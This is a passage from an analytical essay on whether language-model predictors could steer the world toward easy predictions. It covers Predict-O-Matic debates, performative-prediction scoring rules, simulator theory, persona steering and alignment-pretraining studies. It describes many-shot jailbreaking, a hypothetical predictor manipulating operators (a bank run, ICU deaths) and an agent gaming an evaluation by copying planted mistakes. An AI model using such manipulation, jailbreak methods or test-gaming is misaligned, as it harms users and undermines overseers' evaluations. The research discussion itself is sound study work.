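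His other example was an interaction that nobody intended. The system has to complete a sentence about a new EU law. It could predict something dull about corn subsidies, or it could output a plea from a mind trapped in a GPU (the type of chip that runs neural networks), begging for an input of zeros. The plea is almost certainly a wrong prediction, but if somebody reads it and supplies the zeros, hundreds of easy predictions will follow. If the plea's loss is 40 nats higher than the dull continuation's, but the zeros reduce the loss by 1 nat on each of the next 100 tokens, the total loss is 60 nats lower.

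A search over whole texts might therefore choose the plea. Interstice replied that gradient descent would not teach a model to make it. The real text contains "corn", so the update makes "corn" more likely and the plea less likely. Easier predictions later do not count in the plea's favour, because each update takes the inputs as they are. Byrnes answered that he was imagining a side effect of abilities that do help with prediction, rather than a learned policy of seeking easy data. These abilities include finding patterns everywhere, including in the system's own processing, and guessing the wider context of a passage before predicting its next word.

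Another commenter supported part of this, noting that a system that reasons its way to a prediction has to act on unfinished reasoning and may not know which of two conflicting beliefs to change. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. A capable system might therefore make the pyrite error even if the error is illogical. The same commenter pointed out that a system learning only the probability of the next token gains no information by imagining futures, and was not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

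Interstice had the better argument about systems like GPT-2, since Byrnes's scenario required a predictor that chooses among whole stories and nobody had trained GPT-2 to do that. Byrnes also kept changing his mind about what a manipulative predictor would aim for. He mostly expected it to favour inputs that were typical according to its model, and thought it might also favour inputs with little uncertainty. This counts against the scenario as a forecast. But a system that made the pyrite error repeatedly would still push its operators in a consistent direction, even if nobody could say what its goal was.

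Byrnes proposed precautions such as resetting the model between an answer and the data that resulted from it, or clearing its short-term memory at marked boundaries between files. These would stop it from learning about the interaction by experience. He was more worried that a knowledgeable system would work out from general facts that it was an AI and that people react to what AIs produce. He could not see how to remove those facts from its training data.

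### Looking ahead to "apple"

Byrnes illustrated look-ahead with the choice between "a" and "an" after the words "I bought", the same example that Maxwell later used. It is easy to take look-ahead for evidence of steering, so the arithmetic is worth doing. Suppose that the shopper bought an apple with probability 0.3, an orange with probability 0.1 or a book with probability 0.6. Then

$$P(\text{an}) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, \qquad P(\text{a}) = 0.6$$

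An honest predictor has to take into account which nouns might follow, without favoring any of them. A system that steered the text toward fruit would always write "an". One that steered toward easy predictions would always write "a", because "book" is then certain to follow, while "an" could lead to either "apple" or "orange". The honest predictor's expected loss over the article and noun together is 0.898 nats. Always writing "a" reduces this to zero if the system is scored on its own text, but it doesn't help in training, where a person has already written the sentence.

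One of Byrnes's readers used the "a" and "an" idea to test GPT-3 and concluded that it probably looks ahead. This sort of test is suggestive at best, because a model could learn that "an" is common in talk about fruit without representing any particular fruit in advance.

Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine examined the training process itself in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). A transformer reuses its work on earlier tokens, so an error at a later token also adjusts the earlier computation during training, and the model might learn to prepare information in advance. The researchers trained comparison models with those adjustments blocked. They found clear evidence of preparation on an artificial task that rewarded it. On ordinary language, the information that helped with later tokens was mostly information already needed for the current one, though preparation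 increased with model size.

These adjustments train earlier computations to help predict later tokens, an effect that Byrnes's account of backward-looking updates leaves out. They do not reward steering, because the later tokens are fixed and an earlier computation cannot change them.

The 2025 work on Claude and Gemma went further and found specific words that the models had planned for. When a model generates a poem, a planned rhyme shapes the words leading up to it, because the model writes those words itself. A pure predictor would still choose each rhyme about as often as poets do. If a model chose rhymes that made the rest of the poem easy to predict, and did so more often than the poets in its training data, that would be some evidence of steering. The "rabbit" experiment did not test why the model favoured one plan over another.

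### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski returned to the subject in October 2019 with a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that will answer everyone's questions about the future. An engineer worries that the machine may not distinguish its answer from the event the answer describes. It would then treat the probability of the event given the answer as the probability of the event given itself, which is always one, so any answer would look self-confirming.

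Maxwell replied a few days later that an ordinary machine-learning system has no special awareness of itself. The Predict-O-Matic might have information about a device of that name, but it would treat it like any other object. It also could not have its answer while it was still working it out. He contrasted it with a famous stock analyst who plans to write that a share will stay overvalued, realises that her column would make investors sell, and looks for a claim that would still be true after publication. A system does not perform that extra check just because it makes predictions.

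Maxwell thought that if the Predict-O-Matic tried to model itself in detail, it would simulate a Predict-O-Matic that simulates another, and so on. It might run out of computing power or fall back on a rough description of itself. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a system could go wrong.

Several commenters doubted that the Predict-O-Matic would remain unaware of itself. One of them debated the point with Maxwell, and neither persuaded the other. The commenter argued that training favours simple models, and that a system that both makes predictions and knows how the Predict-O-Matic makes them could save space by using the same machinery for both. In doing so, it would come to identify the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell answered that being good at a process doesn't make a system recognise that process in the world, any more than having a brain makes someone a neuroscientist.

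In a more productive exchange, a critic argued that a Predict-O-Matic that correctly accounts for its own influence would make better predictions, so training would select for that ability. The two eventually realised that Maxwell was assuming a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, while the critic was assuming a machine that makes live predictions and learns from what happens next. Maxwell said that the critic's set-up sounded more like reinforcement learning. The critic replied that developers might set up live training without realising that it was no longer ordinary prediction.

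Another commenter described how a rough self-description could do damage. In the example, a machine believes that the box on the desk, which is in fact the machine itself, makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer will affect how carefully they protect the records, and people with insecure records buy more paper and hence more paperclips. So the machine predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would prove correct, and gives that answer itself. Both the answer and the belief about the box are then accurate. That accuracy would preserve the belief once it existed, but it doesn't make the belief likely to arise, and the commenter did not explain where such a strange belief would come from.

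By late November, Maxwell had found other problems himself. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he imagined a system that treats some predictor, not necessarily itself, as always right. The system writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. If the predictor forecasts X in the story and the forecast leads to something else, the system changes the forecast to match. If the new forecast leads to a different result, the system revises again, until it reaches a fixed point, where the forecast leads to the result it predicts. Two predictors without self-awareness could do the same by learning about each other's forecasts, and a single machine could do it if its operators kept asking the same question and updating it on their own reactions.

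When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell admitted that he was no longer sure the revisions would work this way, because a change that improves one part of the story might spoil another. He then offered a version based on beam search, which keeps many partial texts and drops the least probable. If a million of them contain different forecasts by a trusted predictor, the search will tend to drop those whose forecasts turn out false, leaving only the self-fulfilling ones. To avoid this, he suggested asking what would happen if everyone ignored the predictions of this machine and all others like it. Operators could then ask separately what would follow from a particular action.

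Demski thought the line between searching for a fixed point and drifting into one was blurry. If someone often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions become better suggestions. The person's life becomes highly predictable without either the person or the machine searching for that outcome.

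Another commenter gave a small calculation that makes this precise. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine knows nothing about its own influence and just predicts each outcome as often as it has occurred. If it currently predicts A with frequency $a$, the world produces A with frequency $0.99a$. Retraining the machine completely on each new batch of outcomes gives

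$$a_n = 0.99^n a_0$$

Starting from 70%, the frequency falls to about 26% after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. The machine ends up always predicting B, which is easier to predict, without comparing how well A and B would score. The retraction of *Predictors as Agents* is therefore correct that gradient descent does not optimize for the easier future, but the world's response to the predictions may still produce it.

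### What a scoring rule rewards

Later researchers asked what would happen if a predictor did maximise its score. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if reporting one's true beliefs always gives the highest expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and its negative is the loss OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

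In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that a prediction cannot influence the event. They call a prediction performative if it can, and count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecast has been made. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, this happens in almost all cases.

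An example with the quadratic rule shows why. This rule scores a forecast as twice the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points makes the event 2 points more likely, and that the forecast matches the event's resulting probability only at the fixed point, 87.5%. This honest forecast has an expected score of 0.781. If the forecaster announces 100% instead, the event becomes 90% likely and the expected score rises to 0.8. The forecast is now off by 10 points, but it has made the event more predictable, which raises the expected score by more than the error lowers it.

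Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. The probability of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under the logarithmic rule, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, which is unsettling in itself, because the rule is indifferent to whether the bank survives. Trying every forecast in the formula gives a worse answer. The highest score comes from announcing a run with a probability of about 97%, which makes the real probability about 94%. A newspaper AI that maximised its score would cause a run on the bank and also exaggerate it.

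An AI that repeatedly updates its forecast to match the latest results would behave differently. If it starts at 50%, its forecast falls towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast rises towards 90%. Both endpoints are honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent of this kind leads to fixed points under suitable conditions and does not select among them by score. This is the formal counterpart of interstice's retraction. Updating this way removes the incentive to steer, but whether the bank survives then depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

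Changing the scoring rule helps only in a narrow case. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained with one might predict badly where the reward was small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and this is the case that applies to a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random ways for the world to respond, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

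*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that, for predictions with two possible outcomes, strictly proper scoring rules alone do not deter experts from manipulating the world. In a model with audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to do so. Audits suit a financial institution whose documents a court can demand, but it is harder to see what an auditor would demand from a language model.

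Another approach is to ask for a separate prediction for each action that people might take. If they choose an action and then look only at its prediction, the forecast can no longer influence the result, but it can still influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an older example in which one action gives a good outcome 50% of the time and another does so 25% of the time. An honest expert would lead people to choose the 50% action and would have an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If the expert claims that this action succeeds only 20% of the time, people choose the other one, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56 because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance.

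Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the others. If all of them predict honestly, they all score zero whichever action people choose, so none gains by pushing people towards the predictable action. If one predicts dishonestly, a rival can beat it by predicting honestly. Hudson proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing the action, people take the action they prefer, and that among symmetric scoring rules only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee this.

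The results of a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes matched the theory. Models without the competition became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the actions overall, and the benefit to the simulated user levelled off early. Competition prevented this and also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. However, Hudson deliberately let the gradient flow through the prediction's effect on the user's choice, which restores the part of the derivative that ordinary training omits. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the remedy but little evidence of how often the problem would arise by itself.

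Hudson's hospital example shows how much a predictor's behaviour can depend on its training method. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Gradient descent would make the forecast go back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not trigger the extra care, and 90% of those patients would die.

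### Where outputs now become inputs

Even GPT-2 was in an interactive environment, by Byrnes's definition, whenever it wrote text, because each token it produced became part of its next input. But its weights stayed fixed while it wrote, so it could not learn from having influenced that input. For later systems too, it helps to ask separately whether their outputs affect their inputs and whether training rewards them for that effect.

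| Situation | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does training credit the model for the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on web pages | No | No |
| A finished model writing text | Yes | No, the weights are fixed |
| An assistant that searches the web and reads the results | Yes | Not while the weights are fixed |
| Training a new model to predict text that older models wrote | Yes, from one model to the next | No |
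| Reinforcement learning on whole tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping whichever model performs best in use | Yes | Yes, through the selection |

The search assistant resembles Byrnes's solar-cell system. It names a material, and a tool fetches articles about that material and adds them to its input. If it makes the pyrite error, it will favour topics with clear literature over the best answer. The mistake would distort one piece of research but would not change the weights unless developers later trained on a record of the session.

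Developers now train models on a lot of model-written text, some of it included on purpose and some because it is all over the web. While one model is being trained, that text is as fixed as GPT-2's web pages were, and each update still depends only on text that already exists. Over several generations, though, the process resembles the repeated retraining in the bank example, because the routine that picks words from one model's probabilities affects the text that later models learn from. Suppose a model gives one phrase a probability of 70% and another 30%, and people generate text at a temperature of 0.5, a common kind of setting that squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The more likely phrase then makes up 84% of the new text. If the next model learns from that text alone and people use the same setting, the share rises to 97%, and then to 99.9% after another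 generation.

The entropy falls almost to zero, as it would if the models were steering towards easy predictions, even though every model in the series has matched the frequencies in its data. Text that becomes more uniform over the years is therefore weak evidence that any model is seeking predictability. In practice, developers mix in human writing and filter what they use, which slows the process or changes its outcome. People also publish the outputs they like and discard the rest, so later models learn from a selection that reflects readers' preferences.

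Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might exploit its influence on events without anyone intending it. The model might search for predictions with high expected scores, either by design or because it has learned to. Developers or markets might select among whole models. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its predictions affect events. Developers might also replace gradient updates with another method. Selection among models seems the most ordinary, because companies already compare versions and keep the ones that do better with users. If a company scored a forecasting service on how often its published forecasts came true, it could favour a version that makes people more predictable, even if it had trained every version on fixed text with gradient descent.

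Operators can check whether a system's predictions affect its later inputs. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014) describes a method that adds small random changes to a live system's predictions and measures whether later inputs respond to them. Its pilot study used a predictive system inside a search engine. If operators find such feedback, they can then examine whether their training or selection rewards the model for influencing its inputs.

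## Predicting text written by agents

Even a predictor that never influences anything has to predict what agents write, because people wrote nearly all of its training text. The next words in a restaurant review or an argument about football depend on who is writing, what they know and what they hope to achieve. A model that can infer some of this from the text so far will predict the rest better. One participant in *Implications of GPT-2* gave intelligence as an example. Judging how intelligent a speaker is helps a model predict their next words, so a good enough model will continue an intelligent speaker's words with something intelligent, while a weaker one will produce an impression of wisdom, "buzzwords included".

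If $a$ stands for a kind of author, the probability of the next token can be written as

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_a P(a \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$$

where $P(a \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that this kind of author wrote the text so far, and the other factor is the probability that such an author would continue with $x_t$. A network doesn't have to compute the sum in this form, but it will lose accuracy if its predictions ignore the author.

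Suppose that doctors wrote half of the articles about a vaccine and campaigners against it wrote the other half. At one point in each article, the next word is either "safe" or "dangerous". Doctors write "safe" 90% of the time, and campaigners write "dangerous" 90% of the time. Without using any information about the author, a model does best by giving each word 50%, for an expected loss of 0.69 nats. Identifying the author lowers the expected loss to 0.33 nats. Partial evidence of authorship also helps. If the article contains a phrase that doctors use four times as often as campaigners, the probability that the author is a doctor rises to 80% and the probability of "safe" rises to 74%.

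The same applies to what authors know and want. A soldier's letter from 1916 won't mention how the war ended. A tenant who wants a deposit back will describe the clean carpets and leave out the cracked window, and the landlord's reply will probably mention the window first. To predict both the tenant's letter and the reply well, a model needs some representation of two opposed aims. In the formula, those aims enter only through $a$, and no term stands for an outcome that the model itself prefers. Finding that a model represents an author's goals is therefore evidence about its knowledge. Evidence of a preference of the model's own might be that tenants win more often in its letters than in real correspondence.

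Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Someone who writes 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97, may have started with the factors and only had to multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factorise the number to predict what follows. The abilities of human authors therefore don't limit what a model can learn by predicting their text, although human authorship does affect what the model writes.

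### Simulated researchers

Gurkenglas proposed a use for this at the start of *Implications of GPT-2*. A stronger successor to GPT-2 would write one half of a Turing-test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge could not tell that a machine was involved, Gurkenglas thought, people could immediately use the model to simulate many AI safety researchers working on alignment.

The researchers would work in an arrangement called HCH, which Paul Christiano had described a few years earlier. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so it contains itself. A person receives a question and may pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same:

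$$\text{HCH}(q) = H(q, \text{HCH})$$

Here $H$ is the human's answer to question $q$ when they can consult the whole arrangement. In practice, the chain of consultation has to stop somewhere. If there are four levels below the person at the top, and everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, 11,111 people take part. Each works for about an hour at most, but the final answer can draw on over five working years of thought.

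The idea suits a language model rather well. A copy needs to see only its own question and the answers to its sub-questions, which might fit into GPT-2's 1,024 tokens. Copies also take relatively little computing to run, since, as Gurkenglas noted, training takes much more than generating text. As a rule of thumb, processing a token in training takes about three times as much computing as generating one, so the computing needed to train a model on 10 billion tokens could generate about 30 billion. At 20,000 tokens a day per simulated researcher, that would be 1.5 million working days.

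A sceptic in the thread did not see GPT-2 as a step towards passing strong versions of the test. They suggested asking it for the median of five small numbers, a question a judge could easily ask, and expected it to fail at least one time in five. Others argued about the prompt. One participant suggested announcing the transcript of a *passed* Turing test, and perhaps letting a human write the first two replies. A critic preferred to announce a conversation between two people, because a predictor should learn to sound human from human conversations and not from the output of "dumber" programs. The last commenter wanted someone to develop a theory of which prompts are useful and safe.

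Language models have since passed versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt described a particular character, an introverted young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time when it had minimal instructions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 to be an assistant, so the gap is partly due to the character prompt making it sound less like one.

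Gurkenglas was too quick to infer a simulated alignment institute, because imitating someone's research is much harder than imitating five minutes of their small talk. HCH also multiplies errors. If each of 11,111 simulated researchers has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, about 111 will, and the others need to notice their mistakes.

### Superintelligence without a utility maximiser

Gurkenglas made the larger claim that this would be a source of superintelligence that need not involve a utility maximiser. The superintelligence would come mostly from how the imitations are organised. A perfect imitation of a researcher is only as good as the researcher, but HCH uses many imitations, runs them quickly and combines their results.

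The predictor in this scheme would not rank outcomes unless its training had produced an inner optimiser, but an organisation can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. An HCH tree asked to solve alignment would divide up the problem, and if one approach failed, the person at the top could try another. By Grace's standard, a system is goal-directed if it finds new ways to reach the same result, so the tree as a whole would be goal-directed until it gave its answer.

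The tree might be safer than a maximiser because every step passes through a prediction of what a decent human would write. If someone asked it for a plan that involved killing people, the simulated researchers should refuse wherever the real ones would. This protection depends on good predictions, and a good prediction of a real person includes their inconvenient habits. If a researcher found that they could consult thousands of copies of themselves but could not look out of the window, they might well conclude that they were a simulation and want to discuss that instead of alignment, and an accurate predictor would have to write that discussion.

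So Gurkenglas was right that a very capable system could be built from a part with no goals of its own. The post is much less convincing about the whole system, because that system's aims would depend on the question and on the characters that answered it.

### Whose idea of a brilliant solution?

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the *Howl* experiment imagined a simpler plan, which was to prompt a superhuman language model with "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is" and then have it continue sentences about the biggest risks of the solution it had described. Another commenter replied that a stronger GPT-2 would write what an average internet user considers a brilliant solution. They thought a more useful version of the plan would lead back to Christiano's work on imitating an organisation of humans.

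The proposer changed the prompt to one that began "I'm a Turing Award winner and Fields medalist" and went on to report an incredible insight from the previous night. The Turing Award and Fields Medal are the best-known prizes in computer science and mathematics. The proposer argued that a mediocre idea was unlikely to follow.

It is actually quite probable. In 2019 nobody had won both prizes, so anyone who opened a text that way was almost certainly writing fiction, joking or deluded. A prompt is evidence about an author, and its strength depends on who really writes such things:

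$$\frac{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{expert})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{expert})}{P(\text{other})}$$

Suppose one in a thousand people who write about a subject is an expert. If experts boast about their prizes half as often as everyone else, a boast lowers the chance that the writer is an expert to about 1 in 2,000. If experts are 5,000 times as likely as everyone else to write a particular page of correct technical argument, that page by itself makes the odds about five to one that its writer is an expert.

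The proposer also suggested describing several famous problems in computer science, each followed by its brilliant solution, and then describing the alignment problem and letting the model continue. This suggestion does better by this measure because such a list is hard to fake. But its likely author is a textbook writer, who knows the solutions because other people found them. For an unsolved problem, the most probable continuation may be a remark that it remains open.

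The reply about the average internet user is also too simple, because a predictor can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the chess games of players rated no higher than 1,000. When sampling strongly favoured the most probable moves, a model played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good moves, so favouring the most probable move removes many of them. This wouldn't help much with alignment, since averaging can't recover a solution that hardly any of the writers knew.

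*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops this approach, which it calls conditioning, and describes it as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of predictive models. Its main concern is ensuring that the model predicts humans rather than malign AIs. If a prompt demands a solution far better than any human has produced, a capable model may predict that the most likely author is an advanced AI from the future and write what that AI would write, so it would be safer to ask for a somewhat less brilliant solution.

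### What people say about a cure

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, made the most influential objection in reply to Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He began by describing an advantage of systems that predict human language. A powerful system with no specific information about humans might recommend nuclear war if asked how to cure Alzheimer's disease, since the war would leave nobody with the disease. A system that predicts human language well would account for the fact that people don't mean this by a cure.

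But Steiner then imagined training GPT-3, which did not yet exist, on medical textbooks and prompting it for a cure for Alzheimer's. He argued that "it will tell you what humans have said about curing Alzheimer's".

Byrnes answered that getting beyond human knowledge requires three things. Training has to reward understanding the world better than people do, the system has to be capable of it, and the people using it need a way to get the information out. He was confident about all three. He supported the first with the example of the journal article with the missing microscope result.

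The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because different things determine the text in each. The next words in a report of an experiment depend mostly on what happened under the microscope, so predicting them well requires knowledge of cells. The words after "the cure for Alzheimer's is" depend on what the author believes. A good predictor's output therefore goes beyond human knowledge only where the world, rather than somebody's opinion, determined the text. People's choices also affect the text in Byrnes's example, because scientists are more likely to publish experiments that worked. A model that had learned this pattern would predict too many successes for experiments that nobody had run.

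Byrnes agreed that extracting the information was a hard and open problem. He had noticed that GPT-2 could imitate both school essays and fan fiction, and wanted to teach a model one more context, in which the text reveals profound truths. Developers might put a special marker in the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written and then put the same marker in their question. He acknowledged that nobody has any texts containing truths beyond what humans know. He also suggested abandoning text prediction and building a new interface to the model's knowledge, though he had no idea what it would look like.

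Markers do work for more modest purposes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) labelled passages of training text as good or bad according to an automatic score, such as one for offensive language. Prompting the finished model with the "good" label cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. So a predictor can learn what a label means and write accordingly. This does not show that a label could elicit a profound truth that nobody has discovered, because such a truth would not be in the training data, as the offensive and inoffensive texts were.

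Steiner later wrote that he had badly underestimated how useful it would be to simulate human reasoning in words. A model that writes out the steps doesn't need to have the cure ready when it reads the prompt. He still worried that a search for a cure could turn up dangerous solutions. He argued that simulating someone writing in a diary is safe, but that a reasoner who *quickly* finds a cure for Alzheimer's is no longer human. Its methods would be strange, and people could not assume that it had ordinary human motives. Another participant pointed out that a simulated researcher, like a human one, would need a laboratory and assistants to find a cure.

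### What the small GPT-2 wrote

People could test very little of this in February 2019, because OpenAI had released only the smallest model. One commenter tried a prompt based on the AI-box experiment. The prompt's narrator says they had sworn never to let the AI out, since it might destroy the world, and then adds, "But then it said:"

The obvious continuation was an argument for letting the AI out, but the small GPT-2 did not produce one. The AI offers a way to "save humanity" without explaining it, and the narrator shoots at him. He becomes a giant man-eating monster and then, apparently, a human being. A crowd gathers, including a woman with a gun and chained hands, and the narrator keeps feeling that he is about to die. The model reproduced the genre, roughly a thriller, but its text did not reflect what either character wanted. A good predictor would have had to account for what might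 persuade a gatekeeper, because the next line depended on it.

Another commenter had played with the model for some time and concluded that it had a strong sense of genre. When a prompt resembled a familiar kind of text, GPT-2 followed its conventions, though it sometimes drifted into another genre. It did badly on prompts that matched no genre. Mostly as a joke, the commenter tried a Turing test by asking for its name in a question-and-answer format. The model replied "Foulplay", introduced itself as a "Guardian Huntress", and moved on to what looked like forum posts about fantasy card games. The commenter got this answer somewhere between the second and fourth attempts, and said that results varied a lot and sometimes took five tries to become even tolerable.

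Genre gives rough information about the author. Someone who posts about card games has a typical vocabulary and typical interests, and the small GPT-2 could reproduce those much better than it could follow one person's purpose. But a model can also fail a test because of a bad prompt, even if it has the ability being tested. A later commenter ran a test similar to the yes-or-no one that GPT-2 had failed, adding markers to separate the parts of each problem, and reported only a couple of mistakes. The commenter gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a few failed prompts.

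### Evidence that predictors represent authors

Better evidence for the hypothesis came from 2017, when OpenAI trained an earlier kind of network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its researchers found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although the network had been trained without labels for sentiment. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

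Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, collected findings like this in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a text, and that these representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape what they say. He also trained a small model on artificial documents whose authors held conflicting beliefs, and it could still continue a document in keeping with its author's beliefs. This helps to explain why GPT-2, which was trained to predict text by many authors, treated Barack Obama as president after some prompts and Donald Trump after others. Andreas called the models of 2022 unreliable, and described them as building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

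Chess provides a cleaner test, because every player has a rating. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in the records of millions of online games, which contained the moves but no ratings. He then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and it could distinguish strong players from weak ones about 90% of the time. The network had learned to estimate skill because weak and strong players make different moves in the same position.

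Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of skill. When a game began with a series of random moves, the model won only about 17% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Real games that start like that usually involve poor players, so poor play was a reasonable prediction. Adding the internal signal for high skill raised the win rate to about 43%. The model could evidently play better than it had, and the random opening had led it to predict a weaker player's moves. This case resembles the dispute over the brilliant solution, except that chess skill can be summarized in a single number and the model had seen plenty of good chess.

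Work from 2025 and 2026 extended this to personality. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when its instructions called for a trait, such as malice or flattery, with its activity when they called for the opposite. The difference gave a direction that could be added to the activity to strengthen the trait or subtracted to weaken it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked several models to play 275 roles. The resulting activity varied mainly with how closely the role resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. The same direction of variation existed in versions trained only on prediction, where it corresponded to helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The assistant therefore seems to be partly a character that training on prediction had already made available.

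These experiments support the 2019 claim that predictors represent authors, since they changed the representation as well as detecting it. They don't show that the model prefers one character over another. Karvonen's network played better or worse depending on which signal he added, and nothing suggests that it would have resisted either.

### The model and its characters

A researcher who writes as janus gave this distinction its usual names in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). The trained model is a simulator, and the people and things in its text are simulacra. Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which governs how a person and a rock move without sharing the person's aims. A character may plan for pages and then die in the story, and the model will continue with someone who wanted the opposite. Janus also argued that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level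 of skill up to its own limits. Scott Alexander's *janus simulators* explains that on this view GPT is not an agent, a genie or an oracle, the types of AI that people compared in the 2010s. Writers had already suggested much of this in 2019. Janus quoted Gurkenglas's whole post as the earliest discussion they knew of what would happen if text prediction really worked, and one commenter on the *Howl* experiment had imagined "a non-consequentialist AI simulating consequentialist agents". But the 2019 writers lacked settled terms, so they often argued about the model's aims when one of them was thinking of a character's.

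### Texts about well-behaved AI

If a model predicts how characters behave, its predictions about an AI should depend on what people have written about AI. Much of that writing is fiction about machines that turn on their makers, or argument about whether they will. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the models situations in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a bad one.

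Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose the bad action more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. After further training to make the models helpful assistants, the differences were smaller but remained.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, their result is much better evidence than a chatbot's resemblance to a film villain. It fits the view that the model predicts what "an AI" would do and that the documents changed its prediction. That view doesn't require the model to have desires, but the villain's choices would be just as harmful if someone acted on them. The main weakness is that the model only picked an option in a short written scenario, which is very close to predicting how a story will go. A model may behave differently during a long task with real tools.

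For the 2019 debate, the result also complicates the idea that the prompt alone determines the character. A short question to "an AI assistant" specifies little about the character, and the rest depends on the training text.

### Telling a predictor from an agent

Evan Hubinger, who worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Conditioning Predictive Models*, proposed a test that he credited to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez. The tester gives the model a prompt full of examples of itself behaving badly. An agent with good aims should still behave well, since its past failures are no reason to fail again, but a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue to behave badly.

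A well-known attack on chatbots works in nearly this way. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered dangerous questions, and then asked a real one. A few examples had little effect on the leading models of the time, but hundreds often made them comply. After further training to refuse such requests, an attacker needed more examples, but the models still learned from each additional one at about the same rate. By Hubinger's test, those assistants were still predictors to a considerable extent, even after a lot of training meant to give them a stable character.

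The test gives less clear results in mixed cases. People are agents, but a person who joined a firm and found hundreds of records of colleagues answering such questions might decide that this was the job. An agent with bad aims would also continue to behave badly, so the prompt should contain behaviour that serves no plausible goal, such as a series of arithmetic mistakes. Even then, an agent that recognised the test could copy the mistakes and lose almost nothing.

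Pfau described a related difference that may be harder to fake. Suppose small, local edits can safely make a program faster, while edits based on the whole program might break a safety feature. A predictor shown examples of local edits should keep making local edits, because the examples are evidence of how the author works. An agent trained to make programs faster would have a reason to switch methods as soon as another gave a better result.

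## Prompting GPT-2 to act

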